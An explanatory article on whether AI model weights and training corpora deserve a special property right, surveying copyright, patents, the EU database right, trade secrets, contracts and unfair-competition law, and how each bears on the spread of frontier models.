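# Special property rights in AI model weights and training data, and their effect on proliferation

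## What are model weights and training corpora, and how do they spread?

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an AI model behaves. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions or trillions of them. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The training corpus is the data that the developer collected and prepared to train the model. Weights and corpora are both expensive to produce and cheap to copy, and they are poorly suited to existing intellectual property law, which developed around books, inventions and software. Some lawyers and people in the industry have therefore suggested creating a special property right for them.

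Lawyers call such a right *sui generis* ("of its own kind") because a statute creates it for one type of subject matter, outside copyright and patent law. The usual precedent is the database right, which the European Union introduced in 1996 for those who invest substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. A similar right in model weights would reward investment too, but it would also help determine who may hold, alter and pass on some of the most capable software in existence.

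### From corpus to weight file

Developers split the text of a corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and corpora now run to trillions of them. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes a corpus of about 12.5 trillion tokens for the language model of that name. The model's developers started with 19 datasets and expanded to 57 during training. They filtered some of the material and adjusted the proportions throughout. A rival would have to redo this selection and mixing, but the raw material is less exclusive. The research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, points out that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, where others can get it too.

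Before training, the model is only an architecture, a plan of how its numbers will combine, and the numbers themselves are random. Training software then takes a batch of text from the corpus, checks what probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and shifts every weight a little so that the right tokens become likelier. In simplified form, the step that Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, set out is

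$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha \nabla L(W)$$

where *W* stands for the weights and *L* for the loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicted the batch. The gradient ∇*L* gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting a small multiple *α* of it lowers the loss. Computers repeat this until they have worked through the corpus. Nobody writes the resulting numbers or could say in advance what they will be. The product, as Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* explains, is a pair of files: a short run file that contains the architecture, and a much larger one that contains the weights.

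The weight file is far smaller than the corpus. Meta trained its Llama 3 70B model on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 32 terabytes at 17 bits per token. The model's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, less than half a percent of that. Franceschelli and colleagues print totals that are a million times too high, but their ratio is correct, and they use it to argue that training compresses the corpus into the weights, mostly with loss. Some passages survive almost intact. When they tested the model on Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", it gave each word after "green" a probability above 0.9. Copying the weights therefore also copies fragments of the corpus, but far from all of it.

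Most of the expense is computing power. For frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final runs that produced its released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12% of R&D compute spending. Budgets have grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone,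 though that includes more than training.

Copying the weights costs almost nothing by comparison. One of the largest public models, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has 2.8 trillion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. According to RAND, anyone who has the file also needs the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert may be able to infer it from them. Computing power is the bigger obstacle for a model of this size, because no home computer has enough memory to run it. But renting enough computing power to run a model costs a tiny fraction of what developing one does.

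### Open and closed models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls and lets others use the model only through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, usually under a licence, so that anyone can download and run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from closed to open-weight in under two weeks. When Willison (2026) tried it on 23 October in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it was available only through Moonshot's API, and Moonshot had promised to publish the full weights by 4 November. Moonshot kept the promise, and the weights are now on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, under a licence specific to that model.

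People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites Meta's Llama models, which come with restrictive licence conditions and without the training code. A fully open release would also include the training code and data. Licences vary a good deal. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds permissive licences on 61.4% of the top 500 models. The most common is Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not allow limits on how people use the model.

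Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a benchmark score that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The real gap may be larger, because laboratories can reach a score privately well before they release a model. Even so, anyone with enough hardware can now run a model close to the public frontier.

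### Five routes to other hands

A right against copying can only affect transfers that involve copying. AI capability reaches new holders in at least five ways, and not all of them involve copying.

Theft or leakage of the weight file is the simplest case. The recipient gets an exact copy, and so gets everything the developer paid for. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. A right against copying plainly covers the thief and everyone who later downloads the file.

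In an authorised release, the same file spreads with the owner's permission. Copying that the licence allows does not infringe the owner's right, so the right matters only when somebody breaks the terms, for instance by selling a model that the owner released for research. The owner can change the terms for the next model but can hardly recall one already released. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

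People who download weights often change them and pass them on. Fine-tuning is further training that alters an existing model's weights for a new purpose, such as answering medical questions or writing in Korean. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, maps the results as family trees, in which a "child" model descends from one or more "parents". *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. The fine-tuner usually copies the whole parent file and then changes some or all of the numbers in it. A right against copying would cover fine-tuned models only if it extended to altered versions, and its drafters would have to decide how much alteration puts a model outside it. Some methods instead leave the parent's weights alone and store the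 changes in a small separate file. Someone who publishes only that file has distributed none of the parent's numbers, although every user needs a copy of the parent to run it.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, without access to the other's weights. Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) describes the original method, in which a developer trained a small "student" model on the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gave to every possible answer. The term now also covers training a model on a stronger model's answers to many prompts, or having the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers an advisory in which US agencies attributed industrial-scale distillation campaigns to six China-based firms. A right against copying weights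 would not apply even to these campaigns, because distillation doesn't involve copying weights. Only a broader right that covered the use of outputs could apply.

Finally, a company or state can train a model of its own. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion weights, built for the South Korean government's "sovereign AI" project on a budget of roughly 70 days on 512 Nvidia chips. A right against copying does not restrict independent training, because no file is copied. But newcomers rarely start from nothing, because techniques spread through publications, rumour and people who change jobs. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) stress that this is hard to prevent, because a valuable idea can be small enough to leak in a conversation. Since most of a frontier developer's compute goes on finding out what works,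 a follower who already knows should be able to use much less. Denain and Wu found mixed evidence of this in company accounts. MiniMax put a larger share of its compute into final runs than OpenAI did, as the theory predicts, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

Corpora spread in similar ways. A prepared dataset can leak, its owner can publish it, and others can filter and remix it. A rival can also copy the same public web pages itself, without taking anything from the first collector's file.

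### Exclusive rights, contracts and secrets

Developers already use contracts and secrecy to control their models. An exclusive right would add something different, as a hypothetical case illustrates. A developer publishes weights under a licence that forbids reposting them. Ana downloads the file, accepts the licence and reposts it anyway. Ben then downloads Ana's copy without agreeing to any terms.

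The developer can enforce a contract only against the other party, so it can sue Ana for breaking the licence but has no contract with Ben. It could enforce an exclusive right against anyone, including Ana, Ben and people who copied from Ben. For this reason Wolters Kluwer argues that a database right in weights, if the law recognised one, would give open licences "means of enforcement beyond contract law". The developer cannot rely on secrecy against Ana or Ben, because it published the file. Secrecy protects closed weights only while they stay secret and their holder makes reasonable efforts to keep them so. It does little to protect the answers a model gives to customers because, as Sokhansanj observes, anyone with an account can obtain ordinary outputs.

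Exclusive rights differ in scope. A patent holder can stop even someone who arrived at the same invention independently, whereas copyright forbids only copying. Both rights only give the owner grounds to sue, so someone must still find the infringer and bring the case before a court whose orders the infringer must obey.

The economic case for giving anyone such a power is that accepting less access now brings more production later. If a product is expensive to create and free to copy, competition between copyists drives its price towards zero, the creator never recovers the initial expense, and fewer people create in future. An exclusive right lets the creator charge more than the cost of copying, but some people who would have benefited from a copy then go without.

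Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, 1,000 firms would each pay up to $200,000 for a copy, and another 1,000 would each pay up to $50,000. Without protection, copies circulate for free and the developer loses its $100 million. With an exclusive right and a single price, the developer earns most by charging $200,000, which brings in $200 million. The second thousand firms then get no copy, so $50 million of benefit is lost even though supplying them would have cost nothing. That loss is worth accepting if the developer would not otherwise have trained the model. If it would have trained the model anyway, perhaps because it earns enough from a closed service, society loses the $50 million and gets nothing in return. The argument for a new right therefore depends on how much extra production it would cause, which is an empirical question.

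### Proliferation and ordinary diffusion

Proliferation is the spread of the ability to run or build frontier-level models to more people, firms and states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write of "unauthorized proliferation" when know-how leaks, but a developer can also spread this kind of ability lawfully and on purpose by releasing a frontier-level model with open weights.

Ordinary commercial diffusion differs from proliferation in that more people use a model while it stays under its developer's control. When a hospital subscribes to a closed model, it gets answers, but the developer keeps the weights and can watch for misuse, refuse a request or close the account. The developer has none of these controls over a hospital or criminal group that runs downloaded weights on its own machines. Commercial diffusion can still lead to proliferation if a firm buys access to a closed model and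 distils it into a model of its own that performs near the frontier.

Theft, release and the redistribution of fine-tuned weights give recipients a model to run, but not the means to build its successor. Distillation and independent training increase the number of developers who can build models. A right against copying weight files applies directly to theft, release and redistribution, but hardly at all to distillation and independent training.

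## What protection does existing law give?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a property right in AI models as such. According to the legal guide Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a lawyer has to ask what protects each component. Copyright covers the short file of code that runs the model, as it does other software, because programmers wrote it. But this gives the developer little control. Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) explains that the software needed to run a model is simple and interchangeable, so anyone who has the weights can use a different program. The developer's legal control therefore depends mainly on whether the law protects the weights and the training data.

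Two cases help test each law. In the first, a thief takes a secret weight file from a developer's servers. In the second, Ben, from the earlier example, downloads a reposted copy of published weights without agreeing to any terms.

### Copyright

Copyright would suit developers, since it would bind even Ben. But it only covers works that reflect someone's creative choices. In the United States the author must be human, and the Copyright Office applies this rule to AI by asking whether a person had "creative control" over the work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. The Office compares someone who prompts an image generator to a client who describes what they want to a commissioned artist, who then decides how the picture looks.

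Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training. Developers choose the data, the architecture and the training method, and then software sets billions of numbers that no developer picked. They conclude that copyright probably does not protect weights in most cases.

As of mid-2026, according to Chambers, no US decision had squarely established copyright in model weights. One argument for protection compares weights to object code, the ones and zeros of a compiled program. US courts have accepted copyright in object code since the 1980s, even though a compiler generates it and people can't read it, and somebody who downloads a weight file also copies the whole file bit for bit. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, so the programmer's expression survives in the result, while in training there is no human-written text of the model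 to translate. On their view, the comparison works only if choosing data and methods counts as writing the model. A court could still decide that it does.

European law adds a second problem. In *BSA* (2010), a case about a program's graphical interface, the EU's Court of Justice held that expression dictated by its technical function is not original. Nuno Sousa e Silva, who wrote the Wolters Kluwer post on weights and databases, considers this the hardest obstacle to copyright, because each weight is an instruction that can be expressed only as one particular number.

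A model's function doesn't dictate the exact numbers in its weights. Two training runs that start from different random numbers produce different weight files that may perform about equally well. But this doesn't help the developer much, because those differences come from chance, and copyright requires a person's free choices. The EU chapter of the Chambers guide calls copyright in weights "doubtful" for that reason. It also notes that the EU has no equivalent of the UK's special rules for computer-generated works, so a British court might reach a different answer.

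Copyright can also reach a weight file through the texts that the model has memorised. In November 2025 a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters were reproductions of those lyrics. But this gives rights in the file to songwriters, not to the developer. Franceschelli and colleagues consider a broader version, in which the weights are a compressed copy or a derivative work of the whole training set. A developer with copyright in the selection and arrangement of its training set might then claim copyright in the weights too. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would make this argument in court, since copyright owners use it against AI companies.

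Meta once acted as if it had copyright in model weights. In March 2023 it sent takedown requests under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model. It gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests.

### Patents

Patents protect inventions, and a list of numbers, such as a model's weights, is not an invention. In the United States, numerical values alone fall outside the patentable categories. The European Patent Office treats machine-learning models and algorithms as mathematical methods, which are patentable only when they contribute to a technical solution to a technical problem, for example in a medical device or in speech processing.

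Developers have better prospects of patenting methods for building and running models, such as a new training technique or a way of running a model with less memory. US courts have been strict, however. In *Recentive v Fox*, the appeal court for patent cases held that applying generic machine learning to a new field is not enough, because the applicant must improve the machine learning itself. The US patent office has since become more welcoming.

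Ben would infringe a patent on a method only if running the model involved that method. The developer would mainly use the patent against rival developers. In return for the patent, the applicant must publish enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce the invention, although it can usually keep the training data secret. Patents can therefore be valuable to AI developers while doing little to stop people copying weights.

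### The EU database right

The database right protects databases whose makers invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents, even if there is no author or invention. Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (1996) lets the maker stop others from extracting a substantial part of the contents (transferring it to another medium) or making it available to the public. If weights qualified, someone who downloaded them without the maker's permission would infringe the right, and would infringe it again by posting them.

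Sousa e Silva argues that model weights can qualify for database protection, while the French law firm Dreyfus argues that they generally can't. The dispute is over whether a weight file is a database and, if so, whether developers have made the kind of investment in it that the law requires.

The Directive defines a database as a collection of independent materials that are arranged systematically or methodically and individually accessible. Once training ends, a model's weights are fixed numbers stored in a set order in large tables, and software can look up any one of them by its position (say, the third number in the fifth table of layer three). Dreyfus objects that a model has no individually accessible data and is instead a "dynamic configuration" that results from learning, but this describes a weight file poorly. Dreyfus also points out that users can't extract the original training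 data from a model, which is mostly true but irrelevant if the database is supposed to consist of the weights.

Independence is a more serious difficulty. In *OPAP* (2004), a case about football fixture lists, the Court of Justice held that materials are independent if they can be separated without losing their informative or other value. The date of a football match passes this test because it is useful to someone who knows nothing about the other matches, whereas a single weight, such as 0.0173, has no informative value on its own.

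Sousa e Silva relies on a later case, *Verlag Esterbauer* (2015), in which the Court stressed that the definition of a database is broad and accepted that a topographical map could be one. The Court also held that the value of an extracted item depends on how useful it is to anyone interested in it, not just to a typical user. Sousa e Silva infers that weights form a database if some people see value in them.

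But people value the whole weights file, or at least large working parts of it, whereas the Court was asking about the value of the items after extraction. A hiker can still use the position of a spring after throwing away the rest of the map. The closest thing in a language model is probably the table that gives each token its own row of numbers, but even there a row means something only in relation to the other rows and to the layers that process it. Dreyfus is right that a model consists of relationships, and this counts against the weights being independent, though not against their being accessible.

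Sousa e Silva's two arguments are also in some tension, because the copyright argument treats weights as instructions while the database right argument treats them as data. Both can still hold, since the Directive excludes only programs used to make or operate a database, but an opponent would surely raise the inconsistency.

### Obtaining data or creating it

The investment test is even harder to pass because of how the Court of Justice interpreted it in *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2004). The Board had sued the bookmaker William Hill for using information from its database, which cost about £4 million a year to assemble. The court held that investment in "obtaining" contents means the resources used to find and collect existing materials, not those used to create them.

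SCL's *Court of Appeal Cuts Back the Legal Protection for Databases* recounts that the Board lost on this point because selecting the horses for each race created the data in the lists. Checking entries before accepting them was part of the same process, so the cost of the checks didn't count either. The European Court of Justice's *Press Release Nº 89/04* (2004) announced the same result for football fixture lists on the same day. Even large annual spending on creating data therefore does not earn the database right.

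Training looks like creation in this sense, because the final weights do not exist until the run finishes. A court could well treat testing the finished model as part of creating it, like the Board's checks, rather than as "verification".

Sousa e Silva concedes that the requirement is "hard to satisfy" and suggests several ways around it. One is to argue that weights are only numbers, which already exist, so training merely collects them. By that reasoning, hardly anybody would ever create data, since the names of the horses and the days of the week also existed before the Board drew up its schedules.

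A better suggestion is that training gathers information already in the corpus and stores it in a new form, as weights. Sousa e Silva also draws on the legal scholar Matthias Leistner, who has written that expensive structuring of raw data might count as investment in "presentation". On this view, training might qualify because it structures the corpus.

Both versions again have trouble meeting the definition of a database. If the contents are the numbers, users can access them individually, but the developer created them rather than obtaining them. If the contents are the information from the corpus, the developer did obtain them, but users can't look them up individually, because training blends most of the corpus together and loses much of it. A claimant would need one description of the contents that passes both tests, and Sousa e Silva switches between these two descriptions. Weights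 therefore probably don't qualify under the present Directive, although a court that wanted to protect them could find some support in *Verlag Esterbauer* and in the vague word "presentation".

Even if weights did qualify, the right would last only 15 years, counted from 1 January after the maker finishes the database. If the maker publishes the database within that period, a new 15 years runs from 1 January after publication. A model finished in June 2026 and kept private would be protected until the start of 2042, and publishing it in 2028 would extend that to the start of 2044. A substantial change that amounts to a substantial new investment gives the resulting database its own 15-year term. Sousa e Silva observes that retraining or fine-tuning a model could renew the protection this way, though it would be hard to say whether the result was the same database or a new one.

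Article 11 also limits the right to nationals and residents of member states and to companies formed under a member state's law that have their registered office, central administration or main place of business in the EU. A company with only its registered office there must have a genuine and continuing link to a member state's economy. Mistral, a French company, could benefit, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot could not unless the EU made an agreement with their home countries or a European subsidiary qualified. A right in weights on the same terms would exclude most frontier model developers.

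### Does a training corpus qualify more easily?

A corpus fits the Directive much better. Its documents are independent, each keeps its meaning on its own, and software can retrieve them individually. A developer that crawls the web, buys archives, removes duplicates and filters out junk is finding, collecting and checking existing material, which is what the Court of Justice said the right rewards.

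But developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which AI models write for the purpose, and on labels that models assign. The EU chapter of the Chambers guide warns that the line between creating and obtaining may matter for such data. A developer that spends $50 million having its own model write textbook exercises has created them, as the Board created its race lists, so the law might not protect the corpus. If the developer spent the same amount finding and checking exercises that other people wrote, it would have obtained them, and the law would protect the corpus even if it were no more useful.

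The right is also limited in scope. It doesn't transfer any rights in the documents, so their authors can still object to copying. Copying a protected corpus to train on it would infringe the right, but it is much less clear that the resulting model contains a "substantial part" of the corpus, so the owner might struggle to stop the model from circulating.

The United States has no database right, and copyright in a collection of facts or works covers only an original selection or arrangement. The Supreme Court settled this in *Feist* (1991), when it refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory. Henderson and Lemley doubt that training corpora meet this standard. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter it automatically. Taking everything available on the internet is not a creative selection. Deliberate choices about individual sources might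 earn some protection, but only for those choices, not for the data. EU copyright in databases has a similar test, and the effort or expense of making a database is not enough to pass it.

No jurisdiction recognizes an intellectual property right in data itself, according to *Data as an IP Asset Part 2*, a study from the International Trademark Association. Owners have to rely on whichever law fits the form their data takes.

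### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law avoids nearly all of these problems for a developer that keeps its weights private. It doesn't matter who wrote the numbers or whether the developer obtained or created them. In both the US and the EU, information qualifies if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Chambers lists weights and private training data among the likely candidates in both chapters. Protection requires no registration and lasts as long as the information stays secret.

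What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. Holders typically limit which staff can reach the files, encrypt them, watch for unusual transfers and have employees and partners sign confidentiality agreements. Security needn't be perfect, but a developer that left its weights on an open server would have trouble convincing a court that its precautions were reasonable. The thief in the first test case would be liable under these rules and would probably have broken computer-crime law too.

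A Chinese case shows how trade-secret law can work against insiders. *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* (吴 and 郑, 2026), a review of AI trade-secret cases by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describes a dispute over software that recognises what a reader's fingertip is pointing at. The company that developed it claimed its training code and a database of almost a million labelled images as secrets, which it had guarded with confidentiality agreements and access controls. Its chief technology officer left to start a rival, and three core developers followed. Less than two months after it was founded, the rival was supplying a tablet maker with technology equivalent to what the first company had taken 17 months to develop.

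In December 2025, China's Supreme People's Court rejected the rival's claim that it had built its product from open-source code. The claimant had shown that the former employees had access to its secrets, that the two products worked in much the same way and that the rival had developed its product implausibly fast. The rival then had to prove where its code and training data came from, and it couldn't. Shifting the burden of proof helps AI developers, who can rarely inspect a competitor's model and might not recognise their own data in it if they could.

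Trade-secret law has two large gaps. It doesn't stop anyone from developing the same thing independently or working it out by studying a lawfully acquired product, which is one reason claims over a model's outputs are difficult. Protection also ends once the information is no longer secret, so a developer that publishes its weights gives up trade-secret protection for them, whatever the licence terms.

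A leak can have the same effect. The developer can still sue the thief, but once a file is on thousands of computers it is generally no longer secret, and people like Ben have little to fear. Trade-secret law therefore protects weights best before they have spread. The EU's AI Act complicates secrecy for corpora by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, though the official template allows some redactions to protect trade secrets.

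### Contracts

Contracts can fill some of these gaps because the parties can agree to restrictions on things that no property right covers. An employee can promise not to take weights home, and Ana can promise not to repost a model. But Ana's promise does not bind Ben, because he never agreed to it.

People can easily end up in Ben's position. Meta makes people accept its terms before they download a Llama model from the official source, and US courts usually enforce such agreements if users had fair notice of them. But Henderson and Lemley found open-weight models on third-party sites that displayed no terms. People also regularly re-upload models with the licence altered or missing.

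In the United States, even Ana might have a defence. Contract law is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright. In *ProCD v Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeal court in Chicago decided that a promise not to copy isn't equivalent, because a contract binds only the parties to it, while copyright binds everyone. Many courts have followed that decision.

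The appeal court in New York took a different view in a 2022 case between Genius and Google. Genius runs a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of its terms of service, but it didn't own the copyright in the lyrics. The court rejected the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which is governed by copyright law.

Henderson and Lemley argue that this should worry AI developers. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect, because otherwise a company could use a contract to recreate a right that Congress chose to withhold. A contractual ban on copying weights looks a lot like such a right. Their argument might not succeed, though. At least one appeal court has held that claims over unprotectable ideas escape preemption, so a developer's chances may depend on where it sues. A contract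 in which the user promises to pay is also safer than one that merely forbids copying.

### Unfair competition

China has gone further than the US or the EU in protecting weights, through its courts and without a new statute. In June 2020 Douyin, the ByteDance company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, launched a video effect that turned people's faces into comic-book characters. Its developers had trained the underlying model on artists' hand-drawn images paired with real-life images. Seven weeks later Yiruike, the company that operates the app B612, launched a very similar effect. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan and an order to stop.

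The Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin on appeal on 31 March 2025. According to China IP Law Update's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law*, the judges found Yiruike's model highly similar to Douyin's in architecture and in the data of its convolutional layers, the parts of an image model that pick out visual patterns. Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences, and the court concluded that the company had very probably used Douyin's structure and parameters directly.

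The court based its decision on Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause on business ethics, and not on copyright. Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained a commercial advantage from it. Yiruike avoided the cost of drawing the training images and training a model, then competed for the same users. In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court included the ruling in a list of typical cases, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*. Such cases are meant to help Chinese courts apply the law consistently, so the ruling is likely to influence courts outside Beijing.

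This is close to a right based on investment, but narrower than a property right. The court relied on three facts: the two companies were competitors, one effect could replace the other, and Yiruike had harmed Douyin's business. Ben would be at risk if he put the weights into a rival app. If he ran them at home for his own amusement, it's hard to see how that would be unfair competition.

The same clause can protect data that its owner has published. Another case in the review by 吴 and 郑 concerned 1,505 hours of recorded Mandarin speech. A competitor offered 200 hours of it as a free download to attract users to its own site. The first court treated the recordings as a trade secret. The appeal court disagreed because the owner had publicised a way to download them. It also found that the collection did not qualify for copyright as a compilation. The owner still won, because the court considered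 it unfair competition for the competitor to ignore the open-source licence and divert the owner's users. By analogy, a Chinese court might protect published weights against a competitor that breaks the licence, even if the competitor never formally agreed to it.

American developers can't count on the same result. Some US states recognise similar claims for misappropriation or unfair competition, but federal copyright law may preempt them, as it may preempt contract claims.

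### Secret weights, published weights and corpora

According to *Exploring the Interfaces Between Big Data and Intellectual Property Law*, secrecy often protects a large private collection of data well enough, but the owner of a public one needs a right that binds everyone. The same is true of model weights. A developer that keeps its weights secret can use trade-secret law and contracts against most of the people likely to take them, provided that a court can reach those people. A developer that publishes its weights must rely mainly on its licence, though in China it may also have a claim against competitors.

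| Regime | Secret weights | Published weights | Training corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Unlikely, for lack of a human author | Unlikely, for the same reason | At most an original selection or arrangement |
| Patents | Methods only, never the numbers | Methods only, never the numbers | Methods of preparing or using data, not the data |
| EU database right | Probably none, because training creates the numbers | Probably none, because training creates the numbers | Good for EU makers that collect existing material; weaker for synthetic data |
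| Trade secrets | Strong, if the holder takes reasonable steps | None | Strong while secret, none after publication |
| Contract | Binds staff, partners and others who sign | Binds people who accept the licence, but not later recipients; preemption risk in the US | Binds people who agree to the terms |
| Unfair competition | In China, covers copying by a competitor | In China, possible against a competitor | In China, covers some copying by competitors even after publication |

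## What would a special right cover, and who wants one?

Existing law gives a developer little recourse against someone who downloaded a reposted model. A special right could change that. A narrow, copy-only right would forbid copying or distributing a weight file or a version derived from it. A broader, output-reaching right would also forbid training another model on the protected model's outputs. Few people have asked for either, and most scholars who have considered new rights in this area are sceptical.

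### Who has asked for a right in models?

In October 2019 the US patent office asked the public whether existing laws adequately protect databases and data sets used in AI. The Intellectual Property Owners Association replied with *Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020). This trade body had 175 member companies, and its directors then included people from Google, Microsoft, Apple and IBM. It wrote that copyright might protect the arrangement of an AI data file but not the values in it, such as a model's weights. It suggested that this gap "may drive the need" for a sui generis right, for example where a rival could work out the model from the file. It cited the special right that Congress created for the layouts of computer chips as a precedent.

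The letter urged lawmakers to weigh the pros and cons of any new form of intellectual property, but did not demand one. It warned that AI was changing so fast that new laws could be obsolete by the time they passed.

One of the association's committees went further in a November 2020 paper, *Sui Generis Right for Trained AI Models*. A notice from the law firm Marshall Gerstein (2020) lists Ryan Phelan as a co-author, and one from another firm, Barnes & Thornburg, lists Steven Shipe as a contributor. According to a mailing-list post by Stefan Kaufmann of Wikimedia Deutschland, quoted in Tilman (2025), the committee argued that US copyright might not protect trained models because machines create them. Kaufmann says it then reviewed patents and trade secrets, looked "longingly" at the EU database right, and asked for a similar right for trained models.

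Outright support is hard to find beyond this committee. Sousa e Silva and Franceschelli and colleagues argue that the existing database right could already cover weights, but they do not call for a new law. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* complains that intellectual property law gives the least protection to the most commercially important asset, but describes careful contract drafting as the last real line of defence.

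Developers may have little reason to lobby for a new right. They already license their weights as if they owned them. According to a legal overview of generative AI that Tilman quotes, such licences make sense only if there is something copyrightable to license. Lobbying for a new right would come close to admitting that the weights are not copyrightable.

### Japan's rule for shared data

Japan considered the problem before most other countries. A study from around 2016, *Research Paper Concerning How the Creations Made by Use of AI*, examined whether patent law and related laws could protect a "learned model". A model defined as a program together with its parameters counted as a program, so the Patent Act could protect it. Parameters alone were generally just data and fell outside the Act unless they had a certain data structure. Some experts disagreed, because a file of parameters also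 does useful work in a computer.

The study found much the same division in the United States, China, South Korea and several European jurisdictions. All of them could protect the combination of program and parameters, but they differed on whether they could protect the parameters by themselves. Since the program is easy to replace, protecting only the combination leaves out the parameters, which are the part worth stealing. The study recommended more research and did not propose a new right.

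Japan's parliament then amended the Unfair Competition Prevention Act in 2018 to protect "limited provision data", with effect from July 2019. The term covers technical or business information that a company accumulates in significant quantity, controls electronically and regularly supplies to particular people. A typical example is detailed map data that a firm sells to subscribers who log in with a password. The data may be too widely shared to count as a trade secret, but the firm has not made it public.

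The Act forbids certain wrongful conduct but doesn't make anyone the owner of the data. A person who obtains the data by fraud or unauthorised access, or a customer who passes it on in bad faith, commits unfair competition. The supplier can seek an injunction and damages, but there are no criminal penalties. Someone who obtains the data from a wrongdoer is liable only if they know about the wrongdoing. The Act doesn't protect data that is the same as information freely available to the public.

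A developer might be able to use this rule if it supplied weights only to selected customers, behind access controls, but not if it published them for everyone. The rule therefore wouldn't help against Ben. Japan's more recent plans concern creators' rights rather than developers'. Jiji Press' *Japan to Draw Up Rules to Protect Intellectual Property in AI Age* covers a June 2026 government programme that responds to creators' worries about copyright violations by generative AI.

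### Who wants a right in training corpora?

Proposals for training data have a separate history. In its report on the 2019 consultation, the US patent office recorded debate over whether AI warrants a sui generis system of data rights. The Intellectual Property Owners Association opposed one. It considered existing law adequate for data sets and doubted that European-style database rights would promote innovation, since Europe had them and lagged behind China in AI. That comparison is weak evidence, because Europe and China differ in many other ways that affect AI.

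The European Commission suggested a "data producer's right" in machine-generated data in 2017, but it later turned to rules on access. *AI and IP* (Picht and Thouvenin, 2023) describes the Commission's draft Data Act, which would let users of connected devices obtain the data those devices generate and share it with others. The paper also recommends a broad research exemption in the database right so that developers can train and test AI systems on protected data.

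AI developers have mixed interests. A right in data sets would protect the ones they prepare, but it would also give every other owner of a large data set a new way to refuse them access or charge them for it.

### The arguments against a new right

The most direct opponent of a right in models is the legal scholar Begoña Gonzalez Otero, who tested machine-learning models against EU copyright law. In the Wolters Kluwer post *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie or Machine Learning Models*, Gonzalez Otero concludes that copyright would rarely protect a model and would never protect its functionality, which is its most valuable feature. Gonzalez Otero still sees "no justification" for a sui generis right, because developers have practical control over their models. OpenAI, for instance, offered GPT-3 only through an API. Someone trying to copy a model also needs other parts of the system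 and may not have access to the training data.

Gonzalez Otero's argument works for a closed model with good security. It is weaker for a stolen weight file, because a thief can run the model without the training data or the API. Published weights are also beyond the developer's practical control, although the developer chose to give up that control. The argument therefore leaves two situations where a new right could make a difference: theft and breaches of an open-weight licence.

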